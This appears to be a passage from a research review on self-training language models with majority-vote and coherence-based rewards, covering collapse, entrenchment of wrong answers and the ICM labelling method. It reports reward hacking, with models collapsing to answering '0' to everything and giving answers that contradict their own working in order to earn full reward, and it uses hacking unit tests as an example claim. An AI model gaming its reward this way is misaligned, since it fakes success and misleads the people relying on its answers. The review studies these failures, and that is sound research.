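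In *Detecting and Mitigating the Correct-Answer Extinction Window in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning*, Lin, Kuai and colleagues (2026) found a similar pattern with full written solutions. They looked at the MATH-500 problems that a small Llama model ended up getting wrong. Early in training, the correct answer received about 58 per cent of the votes on these problems, but by the final third it received almost none. The near-zero final share is partly a result of selecting problems that finished wrong. The early share is more informative, because it means that training destroyed correct majorities as well as reinforcing wrong ones. Problems whose majority answer had become wrong rarely recovered. The effect was weaker in stronger models.

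### Accuracy rises, then falls

Long training runs often end with much lower accuracy than they would if the model just converged on its original majority answer to each question. That convergence would make accuracy rise and then level off, because a model's most common answer is usually right more often than a single attempt.

Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues (2025), in *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?*, trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with a majority-vote reward on three collections of maths problems, then tested it on competition problems outside those collections. At its peak, the self-trained model was about twice as accurate as the original, whichever collection it trained on. On two of the collections, it reached about the same peak accuracy as a model trained on gold labels. The third, DAPO, has 17,398 harder problems. There the self-trained model kept pace with the gold-label model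 at first, peaked after roughly 400 to 600 steps and then got steadily worse, while the gold-label model kept improving slowly.

As accuracy fell, the reward rose sharply. The researchers read the model's outputs and found nearly random text followed by the same final answer to every question. This earns the maximum reward because the model's answers always match. *Consistent Paths Lead to Truth* (Zhang, Yao and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of answering "0" to every maths problem.

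*When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026) reports that after 846 steps of majority-vote training on science questions, Qwen2.5-3B correctly worked out that a solution needed 68.4 grams of sucrose, then gave its final answer as 0. On a question about a spinning wheel, it derived the right formula and again answered 0. Both responses earned full reward. The model could evidently still do the science, at least on these two questions, but training had led it to give final answers that didn't follow from its working.

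He and colleagues looked for the same rise and fall under five different rewards, using a smaller model, Qwen3-1.7B-Base, and the DAPO problems. One was the majority-vote reward. The other four reward the model's confidence in various ways, and they failed differently:

- A reward for the total probability of a solution made the solutions very short, because every extra word lowers the total.
- Two rewards for low uncertainty per word led the model to pad its solutions with repeated text, which is easy to predict.
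- A reward called self-certainty, which favours predictions far from an even spread over all possible words, declined slowly, as did the majority vote.

The researchers then varied the randomness of the samples, the batch size, the KL penalty and the number of samples per question. Under the majority-vote reward, even the most stable combination collapsed after about 1,000 steps, or about four passes through the problems. Models trained with more samples per question collapsed sooner, within 180 steps with 32 samples and within 220 with 16, while runs with eight or fewer lasted a full pass. A larger vote identifies the model's most likely answer more accurately, so it also reinforces that answer more consistently.

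He and colleagues conclude that collapse is inevitable for rewards of this kind, but the evidence shows only that it is common. In their own experiments, self-certainty stayed stable in several settings, although it brought little improvement. The outcome also depended heavily on the starting model. A Llama base model collapsed by step 40, while a Qwen model already trained on a stronger model's worked solutions was still receiving mostly correct rewards at the end of its run. *Co-rewarding* (2025) adds evidence that the pattern is common, reporting sharp declines under majority voting for three Qwen models, including the one that He and colleagues mainly used.

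### Why large question sets collapse

He and colleagues also varied the number of training problems from 32 to 16,384, always training for 600 steps of 32 problems each. The model therefore saw each problem in the smallest set 600 times and most of those in the largest set only once. Despite the repetition, training stayed stable on 32 or 128 problems, but it collapsed on 512 or more. The difference between 32 and 512 appeared in all three runs with different random seeds.

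Their explanation is that a model can memorise answers to a few problems without changing how it behaves on others. The 512-problem run moved the model's probabilities about twice as far from the original as the 32-problem run did. Shafayat and colleagues also suggest that a model stops learning from a problem once all its attempts agree, because they then earn the same reward. With 30 problems, training soon reaches that point and stops, while a large collection keeps supplying problems on which its attempts still differ.

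The sharpening theorem cannot explain why hundreds of unrelated problems should end up with the *same* answer, because it treats each one separately. Ding (2026), in *Collective Dynamics of Self-Reinforcement*, offers an explanation based on a simple model in which every problem has two possible answers, + and −. The score that decides problem *i* is

*z*ᵢ = *u*ᵢ + λ*v*.

Here *u*ᵢ is specific to that problem, *v* is shared by all the problems, and λ is the strength of the sharing. In a language model, *v* could be a general tendency towards a certain number or format.

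Suppose half the problems favour + and half favour −. Their effects on *v* cancel until random variation in the votes moves it slightly towards +. The model then answers + slightly more often on every undecided problem, so + wins more votes and *v* moves further towards +. Problems on which the model is already confident counteract this shift. With three samples per vote, the threshold between the two kinds of problem is a probability of about 79 per cent for the favoured answer.

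The number of problems matters because each *u*ᵢ changes only when its own problem comes up, while *v* changes at every step. With more problems, each one takes longer to become confident, and the shared leaning has more time to grow. Ding derives a critical number of problems,

*N* ≈ ln(1/δ) / (λ²*G*),

above which the collapse happens. The quantity δ is the size of the initial random imbalance, and *G* is larger when the model starts out less certain. Halving the strength of the sharing roughly quadruples the number of problems that the model can train on safely.

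Ding tested the mechanism on a small Transformer, the type of network that underlies language models. Removing the shared direction prevented the collapse entirely, and restoring it brought the collapse back. This is good evidence that the shared direction causes the collapse in that network. However, Ding's predictions from the network's initial state underestimated how often it would collapse, and nobody has yet repeated the removal in a full-sized language model.

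The theory also fits the results of a simple repair that Shafayat and colleagues tried. They took all the votes once, from the original model, and trained on those fixed labels. Training remained stable, and accuracy was about as good as with fresh votes. Answering 0 to everything no longer earns a reward when the stored labels are 7, 12 and 150. But the stored labels still include every popular mistake of the original model, so this repair prevents collapse without correcting them.

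Restricting training to the easiest third of the DAPO problems also delayed the collapse, even when the researchers chose those problems by the size of the majority, without gold labels. Stopping early delayed it too, and required gold labels on only 1 per cent of the problems. Zhang and colleagues reward exploration, and Liao, Röhrich and colleagues (2026) check the vote with outside tools in *Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning*.

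### Gains that sharpening does not explain

Majority-vote training can make a model more accurate than the original model's majority vote. In results that He and colleagues report, Qwen2.5-Math-7B's majority answer over 1,024 samples was right 50.8 per cent of the time on a competition benchmark before training, and single attempts were right 68.1 per cent of the time afterwards. (They name the benchmark as AIME 2024, but the trained scores match those that Zuo and colleagues give for AMC, an easier competition.) The majority answer must have changed from wrong to right on a good number of problems, because the trained model could not have beaten the original majority vote if no majority had changed.

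Zuo and colleagues found the same during training. The accuracy of single attempts and of the vote rose together, so the model produced better labels as it learned. What it learned from some problems evidently helped it with others. Shared parameters can carry a useful method from one problem to another, although in Ding's account they also push the model towards one wrong answer on many problems.

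The result hardest to reconcile with the entrenchment view comes from an extreme case that He and colleagues designed. They sampled 64 answers to each DAPO problem and selected 32 problems on which the most common answer was nearly always wrong, favouring those where it made up more than 40 per cent of the samples. They then trained the model on these problems with the usual eight-sample votes. In a few early steps, one or two votes happened to produce the right answer. After about 100 steps none did, and the model's answers to each problem increasingly agreed with one another. Yet its accuracy on AIME 2024 and AMC 2023 rose.

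This is a pure case of entrenchment on the 32 training problems, but the errors did not spread to other problems. The model got better at those while it was learning the wrong answers. In a smaller experiment, He and colleagues trained the model separately on each of six problems that it mostly got wrong, and tested it on two problems outside the training set. Its answers to both went from wrong to right. Those two were also the ones it had corrected in the 25-problem test, so they may have been unusually easy to fix.

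He and colleagues attribute the improvement to the model becoming more decisive in general, which helps wherever its leading answer is right. But the cause could be more mundane. They cite earlier work that attributes the first gains from such rewards to learning the correct output format, and Ding notes that even random rewards improve some base models. If either effect explains the improvement here, the content of the 32 labels may hardly have mattered. Training with random labels on the same problems would help test this. Wilson and colleagues argue more generally that wrong votes on different questions can cancel out across a batch.

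For questions with one checkable answer, there is strong evidence that errors on individual questions become entrenched. A wrong answer with a clear lead usually gains more of the vote, and once it is entrenched, more of the same training is unlikely to remove it. The evidence is much weaker that the model as a whole will get worse, since it can improve for hundreds of steps while some of its mistakes become entrenched. Long runs ruin the model when it learns a shortcut that it uses across questions, which can happen even on questions whose original majority answer was right.

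### From a right answer to a better reply

He and colleagues excluded general self-rewarding methods from their analysis. A majority vote requires answers that a program can match, and two free-form replies to a request for advice will almost never be identical. Judgements about replies are easier to count, because the model can compare replies A and B many times and its more frequent verdict can become the label.

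The sharpening formula applies to such verdicts as well as to sums. If the model that picks the longer of two good replies 55 times in 100 has the same slight lean on every pair, three idealised updates with β at 1 raise the figure from 55 to 77, 90 and then 96 per cent. A preference too weak to notice in any single comparison then decides almost every one. These figures are only arithmetic, since none of these experiments trained on preference verdicts. Real leanings also vary from pair to pair, and the longer reply is sometimes better.

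It is also less clear what would count as a mistake. *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (Yang, Fu and colleagues, 2026) points out that open-ended tasks can have several valid outcomes, depending on context and on what people want. If readers split 60 to 40 between two replies, a model that chooses the first 60 per cent of the time matches their preferences. Sharpening would make it choose the first reply almost every time. Whether that is a mistake depends on whether the developer wanted the more popular reply or a record of how much people disagree.

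Collapse would also be harder to spot. Shafayat and colleagues could see the peak because they had gold labels, and anyone reading the outputs would notice a model that answers 0 to everything. Swapping the order of the two replies would easily expose a preference judge that always chose reply A, but not one that always chose the longer reply.

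## The case that coherent labels recover what the model already knows

Wen and colleagues compare a model's answers across many different questions, whereas a majority vote compares its answers to a single question. They argue that agreement across questions is much more useful because it brings out ideas the model already learned in pretraining, a process they call elicitation. *Position* (2026), which favours training language models to be self-consistent, similarly argues that such training adds no new behaviour but narrows the range of behaviour a model can already produce. It leaves open when consistency makes a model more robust and when it makes the model harmfully rigid.

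### How internal coherence maximization searches for labels

ICM gives every possible set of labels a score made of two quantities. One is mutual predictability, *P*. Hide the label of one example, show the base model all the other labelled examples in its prompt, and read off the probability it gives to the hidden label. Repeat this for every example and add up the logarithms:

*P* = Σ log *p*(label *i* | example *i*, all the other labelled examples).

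*P* is never above zero, and it comes closer to zero as the labels become easier to guess from one another. The other quantity, *I*, counts contradictions, such as two solutions to a maths problem that have different final answers but are both marked correct. The full score is

*U* = α*P* − *I*,

where α sets how much predictability counts. Wen and colleagues start with α at 50 and lower it to 20 or 30 if the search turns down too many labels.

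The number of possible labellings doubles with every example, so nobody can try them all. ICM builds one up gradually instead:

1. Choose about eight examples, label them at random and repair any contradictions.
2. Choose another example, which may already have a label. The search favours unlabelled examples that share a rule with labelled ones, such as the reverse of a comparison it has already judged.
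3. Give the example whichever label the base model finds most probable, given all the current labels.
4. If this creates a contradiction, try the consistent ways to label the clashing pair and keep the one with the highest score.
5. Keep the change if the total score has gone up. If the score has dropped by an amount *d*, keep the change anyway with probability e^(−*d*/*T*).

The temperature *T* starts at 10 and falls as the search goes on. At the start, the search has a 61 per cent chance of keeping a change that lowers the score by 5 points. After a thousand steps, the chance is about 2 per cent. Accepting these changes early helps the search leave a labelling that scores higher than its close variants but not higher than some more distant ones.

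ICM's search can also revisit earlier labels, and it repairs contradictions before comparing scores. When a correct new label contradicts an old wrong one, the search can therefore correct the old label, whereas a simpler procedure would reject the new label because of the contradiction. ICM needs two to four steps per example on average.

### Four statements about honesty and unit tests

Wen and colleagues illustrate the score with four claims:

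1. Lying is more harmless than honesty.
2. Honesty is more harmless than lying.
3. Hacking unit tests is more harmless than writing correct code.
4. Writing correct code is more harmless than hacking unit tests.

(Unit tests are small programs that check whether code works. To hack them is to make the check pass without doing the job.)

The four claims can be labeled true or false in sixteen ways, and four of these follow the rule that exactly one claim in each reversed pair is true. The researchers say that False, True, False, True scores highest but give no numbers, so the probabilities below are invented for illustration. Each probability is the one the base model gives to every label in that row when it sees the other three labels.

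| Labels for claims 1 to 4 | Probability of each label | *P* | *I* | *U* with α = 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| False, True, False, True | 0.95 | −0.21 | 0 | −10.3 |
| True, False, True, False | 0.80 | −0.89 | 0 | −44.6 |
| False, True, True, False | 0.20 | −6.44 | 0 | −321.9 |
| True, True, True, True | 0.97 | −0.12 | 4 | −10.1 |

The labelling that approves of both honesty and hacked tests scores poorly because those two opinions rarely go together. The labelling that approves of lying and hacking is about as coherent as the correct one, and it scores lower only because the base model associates the word "harmless" with honesty. If a made-up word replaced "harmless", these last two labellings would presumably score about the same. Coherence narrows the options to a few labellings, and the model's understanding of the word determines which of them scores highest. With a vaguer word such as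 "better", that understanding might include length or cheerfulness as well as quality.

The all-True row has four contradictions, since the formula counts each clash in both directions, but it still scores slightly higher than the other rows. With α at 50, a small gain in predictability outweighs several contradictions, so ICM needs a separate repair step. Wen and colleagues found that maximising the score alone left many contradictions in place. They also found that, without the consistency rule, the search on Alpaca almost always gave every example the same label.

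### How the labels compare with human ones

The main tests used Llama base models and about 2,000 to 2,600 training examples for most tasks. For GSM8K, a collection of school maths problems, the model had to judge whether a worked solution was correct. The table shows the test accuracy (%) of models trained on different sets of labels.

| Task | ICM labels | Labels from GPT-4o | Gold or human labels |
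|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K solutions | 77.0 | 75.1 | 78.1 (gold) |
| Alpaca preferences | 68.0 | 65.2 | 65.5 (human) |
| Author gender | 79.7 | 77.0 | 80.5 (gold) |

ICM also scored within about a point of gold labels on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite popular misconceptions. But it did no better than guessing on a poetry task whose rule the model had no way to know.

Alpaca is the task closest to real preference labelling. Each human training label came from a single annotator, so ICM beat one person's noisy opinion by 2.5 points at predicting the majority verdict of four people. The result is useful, but predicting a majority verdict is far from recovering what people would want on reflection.

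Most of the accuracy seems to come from mutual predictability. An older method, Contrast-Consistent Search, trains a small probe on a model's internal activity to give opposite answers to a claim and its negation. It uses logical consistency but not mutual predictability, and it reached 67 per cent on GSM8K and 53 per cent on Alpaca.

Wen and colleagues then tried the approach on a commercial model. The pretrained version of Claude 4 Sonnet labelled 5,000 pairs of replies, and the researchers trained a reward model on its labels. They used this reward model to train one assistant, and a reward model based on Anthropic's production-grade human labels to train another. A third reward model, built on Claude 4 Opus, scored both assistants' replies. The two assistants scored equally on average, but the one trained without human labels scored higher on chat and safety and lower on maths and coding.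 It also learned faster, although an assistant can learn a reward quickly either because the reward is clear or because high scores are easy to get.

The results were less favorable when the researchers tested the reward models directly. On RewardBench, a set of reply pairs in which the better reply is known, the unsupervised reward model scored 0.79 on average, behind the one trained on 5,000 human labels. On two difficult parts of the benchmark, most of the reward models scored close to chance, while the human-trained one reached 0.66. The unsupervised model did beat a version trained on only 512 human labels.

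The order was reversed with the weaker Claude 3.5 Haiku, where self-made labels slightly outperformed 5,000 human ones. One would expect the opposite if stronger models already contain more of what human labels teach. Wen and colleagues reply that no method can elicit a skill the model lacks, and they still expect self-made labels to outperform human ones once models are superhuman in all areas. Two models are too few to establish how a model's strength affects the comparison.

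### Whether early mistakes survive the search

Wen and colleagues tested whether errors become entrenched by rerunning ICM on TruthfulQA with a small Llama model and all of the starting labels wrong. Accuracy dropped only moderately. They attribute this to the search gradually correcting a few bad labels.

However, only eight labels were wrong at the start of that test, in a training set of 2,560 examples. When the researchers began with a label on every example, either random or taken from the model's own zero-shot answers (its answers without any examples in the prompt), the search often got stuck. The zero-shot start most resembles ordinary self-training. Eight wrong labels are easily outnumbered, but when thousands of labels follow the same wrong rule, they predict one another, so changing any one of them lowers the score.

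The version of ICM used in the Claude experiment begins with a full set of the model's own labels, because the original procedure was too slow and the replies were too long to fit in one prompt. It divides the examples into groups, trains a model on all but one group, has that model relabel the remaining group, and repeats. Its success suggests that training can start from a model's own labels without entrenching their errors, perhaps because a much stronger model gets most of its first labels right.

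Shrivastava, Qi and colleagues, in *Eliciting base models with simple unsupervised techniques*, give two reasons for caution. The consistency rule for TruthfulQA came from the answer key, because ICM had to give two answers to a question the same label if their gold labels matched. One answer that the model recognises can then correct all the others, which makes recovery from a bad start easier than it would be in practice. The researchers also failed to reproduce ICM's results with its official code and the original settings. On Alpaca, label accuracy rose to about 75 per cent, then fell to about 46 per cent before the search had finished 256 examples. On author gender, it reached about 65 per cent, then fell to 60. As with the majority-vote runs, a developer would need an answer key to see where accuracy peaked and stop there.

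Wen and colleagues corrupted gold labels at random until they were only as accurate as ICM's, and found that the Llama models still did better with ICM's labels. Wilson and colleagues found that errors that followed a rule did far more harm than random ones, but the two findings are compatible if ICM's mistakes mostly fall on examples that the model would get wrong anyway. Such labels would reduce accuracy only slightly, but they would leave the model's existing mistakes uncorrected, which is entrenchment in the weaker sense.

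Shrivastava and colleagues also asked how much of the gain requires a search for coherence at all. Their alternative, bootstrapped few-shot labelling, is much cheaper:

1. The base model labels a batch of examples without help.
2. Eight of those examples, half labelled true and half false, go into a prompt with which the model labels a second batch.
3. Labels from the second batch go into a longer prompt, with up to 128 examples, for the final predictions.

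With contradictions removed after each round, this method recovered 83 to 100 per cent of the gap between zero-shot accuracy and accuracy with many gold-labelled examples. Prompts with random labels recovered 53 to 93 per cent of the gap. On Alpaca, a single example with a random label came within one point of the accuracy with gold labels. A random label contains no information about which reply is better, so most of that gain must come from the model seeing what the task looks like. The original prompts also ended in a stray space, which may have lowered the models' accuracy. When "The capital of France is" is followed by a space, Llama continues with a distance in kilometres instead of "Paris".

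These results support the idea that the knowledge was already in the model and needed little to bring it out. They count against the claim that ICM's elaborate search is what finds it, at least on these tasks. They also put a limit on elicitation. When Shrivastava and colleagues raised the number of training examples from about 2,000 to about 30,000, gold labels added roughly ten points of accuracy. The self-made labels mostly added nothing, and some runs collapsed to between 50 and 55 per cent. Fixing the labels in advance prevented the collapse, as it did in the maths experiments, but the extra data still brought no gain. (They did not run ICM itself at this scale.)

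The test sets may also suit these methods unusually well. Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026), in *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, point out that in most of them the model represents no property of the examples more strongly than truth, true and false examples are about equally common, and the model can answer every question. They built datasets that lacked each of these advantages, and no method they tried, including bootstrapped few-shot labelling, performed reliably.

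### When correct neighbours outvote mistakes

Wei, Shen and colleagues (2020), in *Theoretical Analysis of Self-Training with Deep Networks on Unlabeled Data*, proved that a classifier trained on pseudo-labels can be more accurate than the model that produced them, even without new gold labels.

Their proof treats two images as neighbours if small alterations, such as a slight crop, can make them nearly identical. It assumes that classes have a property called expansion. Take any small set of images *V* from one class, and let *N*(*V*) be that set together with all its neighbours. If *P*(*V*) is the share of the class that *V* makes up, expansion by a factor *c* means

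*P*(*N*(*V*)) ≥ min{*c P*(*V*), 1}

for every *V* whose share is no larger than a chosen limit.

Suppose the first model mislabels 10 per cent of each class and *c* is 6. The mislabelled images and their neighbours then make up at least 60 per cent of the class, so at least 50 per cent of the class are correctly labelled neighbours of mistakes. A new classifier trained to match the old labels and give neighbours the same answer can't fully do both, and it contradicts fewer of the old labels by overruling the 10 per cent than by overruling the 50 per cent.

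The theorem requires that the first model mislabel less than a third of every class, and that *c* be greater than 3. (In the bound, *c* is also capped at 1 divided by the worst class's error rate.) The best classifier under this training objective then satisfies

new error ≤ [2/(*c* − 1)] × pseudo-label error + [2*c*/(*c* − 1)] × μ,

where μ limits how often a small alteration can carry an image across the true boundary between classes. With *c* at 6 and μ close to zero, an error of 10 per cent falls to at most 4. With *c* at 3 the first factor is 1, and the guarantee is worth nothing. The bound describes the classifier that best meets the objective, and training may not find it.

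For a language model, the nearest equivalent of a neighbour is a reworded or closely related question. If a model gets a sum wrong in one wording and right in ten others, conditions favour correction. If it answers in every wording that people use ten per cent of their brains, all the neighbours of the mistake are also mistakes. This set has an expansion factor of 1, and a model that keeps the error is perfectly consistent with its old labels and across its own answers. The birthday greetings in the spam filter are another such closed group. Even a tiny closed group breaks the theorem's condition, which requires every small set to have enough neighbours outside it. Where wrong answers outnumber right ones among the neighbours, training for consistency can turn the right ones wrong.

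### Coherence as a preference for short descriptions

ICM compares questions that need not resemble each other, so a theory about neighbours doesn't cover it. Qiu, Ismail and colleagues (2026) offer a theory that does in *Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization*. They define coherence as the logarithm of the joint probability that a model gives to a whole set of answers, with each answer predicted from those before it. ICM's mutual predictability is similar, but the model predicts each answer from all the others.

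In their toy example, 30 per cent of people put mayonnaise on both burgers and fries, and nobody puts it on only one of them. The other 70 per cent split evenly among the four combinations of mustard or something else on the burger with ketchup or something else on the fries. For burgers alone, a model should give mustard and "other" a probability of 35 per cent each, ahead of mayonnaise at 30. But mayonnaise on both is the most probable pair of answers, at 30 per cent against 17.5 for any other. Choosing labels for coherence can therefore change the model's most probable answer to a single question, which a majority vote on that question would only reinforce. It could also replace two correct answers with two wrong ones that fit together.

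A set of answers with probability *p* takes −log₂ *p* bits to write down in an ideal code, so the mayonnaise pair costs 1.74 bits and its rivals 2.51. The most coherent set is the one with the shortest description. Statisticians have long favoured short descriptions as a form of regularization, which means penalising complicated explanations so that a learner doesn't mistake noise for a pattern. Qiu and colleagues prove a bound of this type. If *N* randomly chosen questions have gold labels, and a set of answers takes *L* bits to describe, then with probability 1 − δ its accuracy on those questions differs from its accuracy on all questions by at most

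√[(2*L* + log₂ e + log₂(1/δ)) / 2*N*].

With a thousand gold labels and δ at 0.01, the limit is about 16 percentage points for a 20-bit description and 45 for a 200-bit one. They also prove that the best guarantee of this kind comes from measuring description length with the model closest to the source of the data, which in practice means a pretrained language model. They note that this optimises a worst-case bound, and that they have not compared coherence with other kinds of regularization empirically.

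The bound is uninformative when *N*, the number of gold labels, is zero, as it is in ICM. The researchers conjecture that the pretraining text acts as the supervision, so a search for coherence under the pretrained model implicitly takes that text into account. They support this with an informal argument. The theorem therefore supports using coherence alongside gold labels, but the case for using it in place of them rests on the conjecture.

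Qiu and colleagues also discuss the objection that a conspiracy theory can be perfectly coherent. They reply that a pretrained model assigns most such theories a low probability because they contradict so much of its training data. They say this protection requires the true set of answers to be more probable under the pretrained model than a typical set drawn from it, though the true answer need not be the most probable one on every question. Otherwise the search may settle on a set that is coherent but false. They add that wrong ideologies, such as the defence of slavery, have usually broken down when exposed to new observations or ideas. That is a fair point about history, but those observations and ideas came from outside the ideology, and a model that only rereads its own answers receives no such outside input.

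Some of their early experiments support the theory. In one, a very small judge model rated GPT-5's solutions to difficult maths problems, some honest and some deliberately misleading. When it scored solutions one by one, it gave the misleading ones higher probabilities. When the researchers used the same judge to measure how well solutions to related problems fitted together, the honest ones scored higher. In another test, a one-billion-parameter Llama model repeatedly revised its answers to 100 school maths problems, each in light of the others. Accuracy rose from 24.9 to 35.6 per cent over 40 rounds, and from about 30 to 40 per cent on questions outside the set. Accuracy in each run's best round averaged 45.9 per cent, so many runs had declined by the end, although picking the best round exaggerates the drop.

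In another experiment, a model's answers became more coherent with one another but no more correct. Claude 3.5 Haiku answered twelve science questions and four emotional ones, such as a message from someone who had just lost a job, and revised the answers over 2,048 rounds. The science answers drifted into the style of the emotional ones. Asked about photosynthesis, the model wrote "A sacred invitation to explore the remarkable, infinite creativity of biochemical becoming". The researchers chose the clearest of three set-ups, so this may not be typical. Still, the emotional style took over even though only a quarter of the questions were emotional, so the process apparently favored the style that was easiest for the model to continue over the most common one.

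### A preference judge trained on its own verdicts

Prasad, Yuan and colleagues (2024) apply the idea of agreement to preference pairs in *Self-Consistency Preference Optimization*. Using problems without gold labels, they train a model to prefer solutions with consistent answers to solutions with inconsistent ones. On school and competition maths, this came close to training with gold labels, and combining the two did better still. On a set of logic puzzles, an 8-billion-parameter Llama model trained this way outperformed the 70-billion version. But the preferred solution is only the one with the more common final answer, so the method has the same limits as a majority vote.

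Liang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *ConsistRM*, deal with preferences proper. Their reward model reads two replies, writes a critique and names the better one. For each pair it gives eight verdicts, counted as −1 for reply A and +1 for reply B. The label is the sign of

average of the current verdicts + average of the labels from earlier rounds.

If five of the eight current verdicts favour A, their average is −0.25. If three of four earlier labels favoured B, their average is 0.5. The sum is positive, so the label is B and the five verdicts for A are penalised. Verdicts that match the label earn a point, plus a small bonus if their critiques are among the most similar to the others. If the sum is zero, the pair earns nothing.

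The memory keeps the labels from swinging suddenly, and it seems to matter, since average benchmark accuracy fell by about three points without it. But it can also preserve an early mistake. Suppose every stored label for a pair wrongly favours A. Even if all eight new verdicts favour B, the sum is zero, and the model skips the pair for that round. If only seven favour B, the label is still A.

Even so, the labels' accuracy rose from about 80 per cent to 91.5 per cent over 320 steps. Liang and colleagues then tested the final reward models on five benchmarks. These are the averages for Qwen3-8B, in per cent.

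| Training | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| None beyond the original model | 70.9 |
| Majority vote on current verdicts | 71.7 |
| Reinforcement learning on human labels | 72.5 |
| ConsistRM | 73.5 |

The benchmark labels come from outside the model, so the 2.6-point gain can't just be the model agreeing with itself. One benchmark, JudgeBench, counts a verdict only if the model gets it right with the replies in both orders, which exposes a judge that favours whichever reply comes first. The benchmarks are much weaker evidence about faults that people share with the model. If annotators and the model both favour a confident tone, strengthening the model's preference for it would raise the score. For the 8-billion-parameter model, the largest advantage over training on human labels came on a benchmark of votes by chatbot users, who may be strongly influenced by a pleasing manner. For the 4-billion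 version it came on JudgeBench, so there is no clear pattern.

Liang and colleagues also retrained the model without the wrong pseudo-labels, and average accuracy barely changed, from 73.5 to 73.3. They attribute this to how few wrong labels remained late in training. The result could also be explained by scattered errors that mostly cancelled out, or by benchmarks that could not detect the harm.

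The researchers also used human labels to filter the training set. Before training, they removed every pair on which all eight of the model's verdicts matched the human label. The filter kept the pairs that the model always got wrong, so in that respect it made the task harder. A developer without human labels could not apply this filter, because eight identical verdicts could mean that the model is always right about a pair or always wrong.

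## Popular misconceptions and whether errors are scattered or shared

When Liang and colleagues removed the wrong labels from their reward model's training data, its accuracy hardly changed. Wilson and colleagues offer a general explanation for results like this. They argue that a model can learn from its own labels, even if many are wrong, as long as its mistakes on different questions have nothing in common, but that training reinforces the bias if the mistakes all lean the same way. The entrenchment and coherence arguments first diverge here, because the entrenchment argument considers one question at a time, while the coherence argument relies on what a model's answers to many questions share. Popular misconceptions are a good test case because they appear repeatedly in a model's training text.

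### Why a wrong label barely moves its own question

For each question in a batch, training computes a gradient, the change in the model's parameters that would make the rewarded solutions more likely. It then adds up the gradients and updates the parameters once, which affects every question because they all use the same parameters. The sharpening formula instead treats each question as if it had its own parameters, and under that assumption a wrong majority can only grow.

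Wilson and colleagues measured how much training on one question affects a model's output on others. In a test of just eight questions on Qwen3-1.7B-Base, a small step along a question's own gradient changed the model's output on that question only 1.7 to 1.9 times as much as a step along another question's gradient did. In a batch of 64, a question's own gradient accounted for less than 1 per cent of the change in its output on each of the three models they checked.

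They then looked at the first training batch of a larger model, Qwen3-4B-Base, where the majority answer was wrong on 76 questions. They estimated that the update from the whole batch still made correct solutions more likely on 82 per cent of those questions. For each mislabelled question, training on the other questions pushed the model towards the right answer about as strongly as it would have with gold labels, and the question's own wrong label had very little effect. ICM's search can replace a wrong label, whereas here the label stays wrong but the rest of the batch usually outweighs it.

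### Shrinkage and misdirection

To see when this works, Wilson and colleagues split the update from majority votes into two parts:

vote update = (1 − β) × gold update + sideways part.

The sideways part is at right angles to the gold update. The shrinkage, β, is the share of the gold update that is missing from the update the votes produce. Shrinkage acts much like a smaller learning rate, so the model moves in the same direction but more slowly. For example, if someone flips 20 per cent of gold labels at random, the expected update keeps its direction but is 40 per cent shorter.

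The misdirection, *R*, is the length of the sideways part divided by the length of the gold update. It changes where the model goes. Its size depends on how arrows add up. If *B* arrows have typical length *s* and average alignment ρ, which is roughly the mean cosine between pairs of them, the squared length of their sum is

*B* *s*² × [1 + (*B* − 1)ρ].

If the arrows have no alignment, they mostly cancel and their sum grows only as the square root of *B*, but with any positive alignment it eventually grows in proportion to *B*.

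Now let a fraction ε of the *B* questions in a batch have wrong labels. The gold gradients have typical size *s* and alignment ρ. The sideways errors have typical size *s*ₑ and alignment ρₑ, and there are ε*B* of them. Applying the rule to both sums and dividing gives

*R*² = ε × (*s*ₑ/*s*)² × [1 + (ε*B* − 1)ρₑ] / [1 + (*B* − 1)ρ].

In a batch of 256 questions with 20 per cent wrong labels, about 51 questions are mislabelled. This example assumes that the errors are as large as the gold gradients and that the gold alignment is 0.02, close to what Wilson and colleagues measured for Qwen3-4B-Base on questions with a correct majority. The denominator of the last fraction is 1 + 255 × 0.02 = 6.1. If the errors are unaligned, the numerator is 1 and *R* is about 0.18. If their alignment is 0.045, the numerator is about 3.26 and *R* is about 0.33.

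A batch ten times as large reduces the first figure to 0.06 but the second only to 0.30. As the batch grows further, the misdirection from unaligned errors approaches 0, however common they are, while the misdirection from aligned errors stays at 0.30. Only fewer, smaller or less similar errors would lower it.

If there is no shrinkage, a misdirection of 0.30 turns the update by about 17 degrees. The model would still learn mostly the right things, but it would also learn the shared mistake a little more firmly at each step, and its overall accuracy could rise for a long time while that happened.

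### What the gradients showed

Even two gold updates from different questions do not match, because most of each gradient is specific to its question. To account for this, Wilson and colleagues split the questions at random into two halves and computed three cosines across the halves: votes with gold (*X*), gold with gold (*Y*) and votes with votes (*Z*). The ratio *X*/√(*YZ*) estimates how closely the two kinds of update would align with an unlimited supply of questions.

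| Model | Gold with gold | Votes with gold | Corrected cosine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B-Base | 0.842 | 0.834 | 0.998 |
| Qwen3-4B-Base | 0.606 | 0.600 | 0.999 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.799 | 0.818 | 1.010 |
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 0.371 | 0.360 | 0.997 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 0.438 | 0.399 | 1.013 |

The corrected cosine is 1 within error on all five models, though it can come out slightly above 1 because it is a ratio of estimates. On Qwen3-4B-Base, the gold gradients shared a clear direction, while the errors in the votes were about as unaligned as the gradients from a random reward.

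The researchers also compared different kinds of reward on the same answers from Qwen3-1.7B-Base. The error alignments are in thousandths.

| Reward | Answers scored wrongly | Error alignment | Corrected cosine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gold labels, flipped at random | 20.4% | 1.2 | 1.01 |
| Gold labels, flipped by length | 20.4% | 42.8 | 0.29 |
| Majority vote | 7.5% | 0.3 | 1.00 |
| Answer of one randomly chosen solution | 18.9% | 6.3 | 0.96 |
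| A ready-made reward model | – | 54.3 | 0.98 |
| Length of the solution | – | 14.2 | −0.42 |

Randomly flipping as many as 31 per cent of the labels left the direction intact. Flipping only 10 per cent by the length rule lowered the cosine to 0.77, and the effect grew on every model as the rule flipped more labels.

The length rule turned the update much further than the 17 degrees in the worked example. One likely reason is that each flip affected a single solution, and the model wrote sixteen per question. Most questions probably had at least one flipped label, so the fraction of affected questions was close to 1 instead of 0.2.

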